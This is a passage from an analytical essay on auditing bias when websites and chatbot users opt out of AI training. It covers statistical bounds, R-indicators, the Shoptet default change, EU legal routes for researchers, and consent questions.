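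Even a small sample of the missing text can rule out the worst possibilities if everyone sampled agrees to the review. The chatbot example used for reweighting had 9.5 failures per 100,000 available conversations and 20% of conversations missing, so the true rate could be as high as 20,008 per 100,000. If reviewers grade 2,000 withheld conversations and find no failures, the rate among withheld conversations is probably below 150 per 100,000 (with 95% confidence), and the overall rate is below about 38 per 100,000.

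If only 1,200 of the 2,000 users agree, the upper limit rises again to about 8,000 per 100,000, because every conversation from people who refused twice could be a failure. That is very unlikely, but the sample can't rule it out. Interviewers would respond by asking again, but a company that kept asking people who had already refused would make its opt-out hard to take seriously.

The company could instead run an automated grader, like the one in OpenAI's Deployment Simulation, over all withheld chats and publish only the totals. If the model fails in 32 of every 100,000 withheld conversations, a million of them would contain about 320 failures, enough to estimate the rate to within about 11%. A panel of 2,000 would probably contain one failure or none. But unless someone reads the chats, nobody can check whether the grader misses indirect requests. The best design probably uses conversations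 from consenting users to measure the grader's mistakes and totals from everyone else to estimate the failure rate.

Whether a company may do this depends on what it has promised. Google's privacy notice, for example, lets it use such chats to protect its users and the public. A failure count arguably serves that purpose, but users could not be expected to foresee it. End-to-end encryption, in which only the sender and recipient can read a message, sets a much stricter limit. Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues (2025) explain in *How To Think About End-to-End Encryption and AI* that such a service must learn nothing about a message's content, not even whether it contains a given word. A company that had promised end-to-end encryption would break that promise by counting failures on its servers.

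### Archived copies and changed defaults

Many sites that now refuse AI training did not do so in 2022, and Common Crawl still has their old pages. An auditor can compare what these sites published in 2022 with what sites that never refused published that year. Using the same year for both groups prevents changes in the news from looking like effects of refusal. An audit could also add labels for accuracy and first-person accounts to the topic and format labels that Fan and colleagues used.

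Old pages may be a poor guide to what a site publishes now, so the auditor should also read some current pages. Sites that opted out from the day they opened have no earlier copies. Archives will become less useful as more sites block the crawlers that fill them. In the five countries Lawenda covers, between 0.5% and 7.2% of opt-outs consist only of a block on CCBot, which also collects pages for research and archiving. In *The Free and Open Web Is Under Attack at the IETF*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Noble (2026) defends automated access partly because people use it to preserve and analyse online information.

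A change in a platform's default gives the auditor something closer to an experiment. In August and September 2026, the shop platform Shoptet began refusing AI training on behalf of its merchants, regardless of what each one sold or wrote. Common Crawl can still collect these shops' pages, but a developer that honors the opt-out would delete them, so the auditor has both the missing text and the remaining text.

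An auditor could test reweighting directly by deleting the Shoptet shops that refuse, reweighting the other Czech shops by size and type of product, and checking whether the result matches the full collection. The auditor could also compare the Shoptet shops with similar shops whose owners wrote their own refusals. If the text from those shops is more unusual, owners' own decisions probably cause more bias than defaults do.

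It is safer to compare all Shoptet shops with all other shops, before and after the change. Comparing Shoptet shops with and without the signal would be a mistake, because merchants who changed the setting may differ from those who left it alone. The date of the change also needs checking on more shops, since it rests on archived files from 25.

An audit of Shoptet's change cannot show much about harms such as self-harm or extremism, because the missing text is mostly about products. Comparing commercial models from before and after the change would not reveal its effect on training either, since most AI crawlers do not yet read Content Signals.

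### One number for uneven losses

An auditor who has recorded the traits of both refusing and remaining sites can summarise how unevenly they stay. Schouten and colleagues propose the R-indicator, where R stands for representativeness:

```
R = 1 − 2 × (standard deviation of the propensities)

largest possible bias = (1 − R) × (standard deviation of the trait)
                        / (2 × mean propensity)
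```

R is 1 if every unit is equally likely to stay, and it falls as the propensities become more uneven. The second formula gives an upper limit on the bias in any trait, provided the propensities are right.

Among the news sites that Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues compared, 40% of reputable sites and 91% of misinformation sites allow every AI crawler, which gives an R of 0.65. This limits the bias in the share of misinformation sites to just under 13 percentage points. The share rises from 13.4% of all the sites to 26.1% of those that allow every crawler, which reaches the limit because R was calculated from the same two groups that define the share.

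R can be misleadingly high when the missing text is on a rare topic. In the example where a corpus loses half its documents on such a topic, R is 0.88, compared with only 0.80 for the Dutch labour survey before its follow-up. R is high because 98% of the documents have almost the same propensity. If the auditor had not recorded the topic, R could be close to 1.

R is more useful for comparing successive crawls or sets of chats, as long as the auditor uses the same traits each time. It can show that a sample has become less representative as it grew. In a 1998 Dutch survey, a second month of interviews raised the response rate from 47% to 60%, but the share of respondents with a parent born abroad fell from 12.9% to 12.5%, further from the true 15.0%. A company that persuaded more users to share their chats could also end up with a less representative sample.

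*A Validation of R-Indicators as a Measure of the Risk of Bias* (Roberts, Vandenplas and Herzing, 2020) checked the method against a real follow-up. A Swiss survey had interviewed 1,506 of 2,850 people, and 583 of the others later answered a short questionnaire. Nine of the 17 answers compared were biased, and weighting by details in official records, such as age and nationality, removed the bias from only three. After weighting, 54% of the original respondents had complete trust in the justice system, compared with 45% of those followed up. The real gap may be larger, because the people who answered the follow-up seemed to resemble the original respondents more than those who refused twice. An R-indicator for chats, calculated from users' countries and subscription plans, could similarly miss bias in what users talk about.

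### What the law lets an auditor see

In the European Union, universities and other non-profit research organisations have the clearest right to study pages whose owners have opted out of AI training. Article 3 of the 2019 copyright directive lets them copy works for text mining in scientific research if they have lawful access. Owners can reserve their rights only against Article 4, the broader exception that commercial developers use. Cloudflare's managed robots.txt file describes its restrictions as reservations under that article. Lawenda notes that a site's terms of service cannot override the research exception either.

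The research exception does not require a site to let a researcher's crawler past its security measures, and privacy law still applies. A commercial AI company cannot rely on the exception to audit its own corpus. Courts are still deciding how these rules apply to AI. A photographer has sued LAION, a non-profit that compiles image datasets, and in 2024 a Hamburg court accepted the research exception as a defence. Germany's Federal Court of Justice scheduled a hearing for September 2026 but had not ruled by October, according to Lawenda. The EU's Court of Justice also had a pending case on whether training a language model copies works at all.

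The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The requirement has applied to new models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. Under the Commission's template, they must list the most heavily scraped tenth of domains, with a shorter list for small companies. If a newspaper is on one model's list but missing from the next, an auditor has a reason to investigate. However, the newspaper may have opted out, fallen below the threshold or failed a quality filter, and small sites may never appear on the list.

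It is also unclear which opt-outs a developer must obey. The Commission consulted on a list of recognised opt-out methods from December 2025 to January 2026 but had not published the list by October.

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request non-public data from very large platforms and search engines to study risks to society, under detailed rules in force since October 2025. Researchers have to explain why they need the data and how they will protect it. They could use the data to compare abuse on a social network with the replies that counter it, both of which the network may withhold from crawlers. Article 40 covers a chatbot only if the Commission has designated the service as a very large platform or search engine. None of these three routes gives an outsider a general right to read opted-out chats.

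### Does refusing training also refuse evaluation?

None of the main opt-out schemes has a category for evaluation. The September 2026 draft by Keller and Thomson covers AI training, AI use and search. A site that refuses only training has expressed no preference about the other two, and the draft does not recommend how to treat an unknown preference. Adding a category for evaluation would require another standard. The standards effort began nearly two years ago, according to Cooper's *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (2026), and the working group still has no consensus on the existing categories.

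The schemes even differ on whether using a language model to label pages for an audit counts as AI use. Keller and Thomson's draft defines AI use as giving text to a generative model but excludes models used for classification, so labelling seems to fall outside it. Cloudflare's equivalent, "ai-input", covers putting content into any AI model, so it probably includes labelling. An auditor can avoid the question by having people label the pages.

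Other signals apply only to training. OpenAI has promised to honour the shared token for "foundational generative AI training". A Czech standard from SPIR, an internet industry association, covers training general AI models and building datasets for that purpose, so it would not cover a dataset built only for an audit. A rule against a named crawler has no stated purpose, so it applies whether the company wants to train on the pages or test a model with them.

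### Does an audit override the refusal?

The lack of a separate opt-out for evaluation doesn't mean that users consent to it. Someone who turns off training after telling a chatbot about an assault may not want anyone to study the conversation. Opting out loses much of its meaning if researchers may still examine whatever people withhold.

Companies could ask for consent to evaluation separately from consent to training. Some people who object to a company profiting from their words might accept an independent safety check, though people who refuse both would still be missing from the data. Knodel and colleagues recommend that AI features in encrypted services be off until users choose them, and stress that consent has to be clear, specific and easy to manage over time. They also raise the problem of group consent. A user can agree to share a conversation about his sister's illness without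 her agreement.

Members of a voluntary panel know from the start that researchers will read their chats, so the reading doesn't surprise them. But knowing this may change what they write, and volunteers are self-selected, so a panel is better for checking an automated grader than for estimating how often a chatbot fails.

Publishing only totals protects individuals, especially if the company leaves out very small groups, but a program has still processed their conversations. The totals can also harm opted-out users as a group. If a company announced that opted-out chats contained far more talk of self-harm, turning off training would start to look like a sign that someone had discussed it. Knodel and colleagues describe a similar effect in messaging apps, where encryption protects people better when using it doesn't stand out.

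The objection is weaker for many websites, because the owner may never have chosen to opt out. According to Lawenda, a Hamburg appeal court's judgment leaves open whether a platform's default counts as the rights holder's own refusal. Lawenda suggests interviewing owners to find out whether they know about the setting. Even where the owner did choose to opt out, having people read a small random sample of public pages, without training a model on them, seems a modest intrusion.

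An audit is a bigger request to make of an Indigenous community that withholds its stories because outsiders have studied them without permission before. The community could keep the text, choose the questions, label its own documents and share only the counts. If it declines, the auditor can report that part of the corpus as unknown and calculate how much the missing text could change the result.
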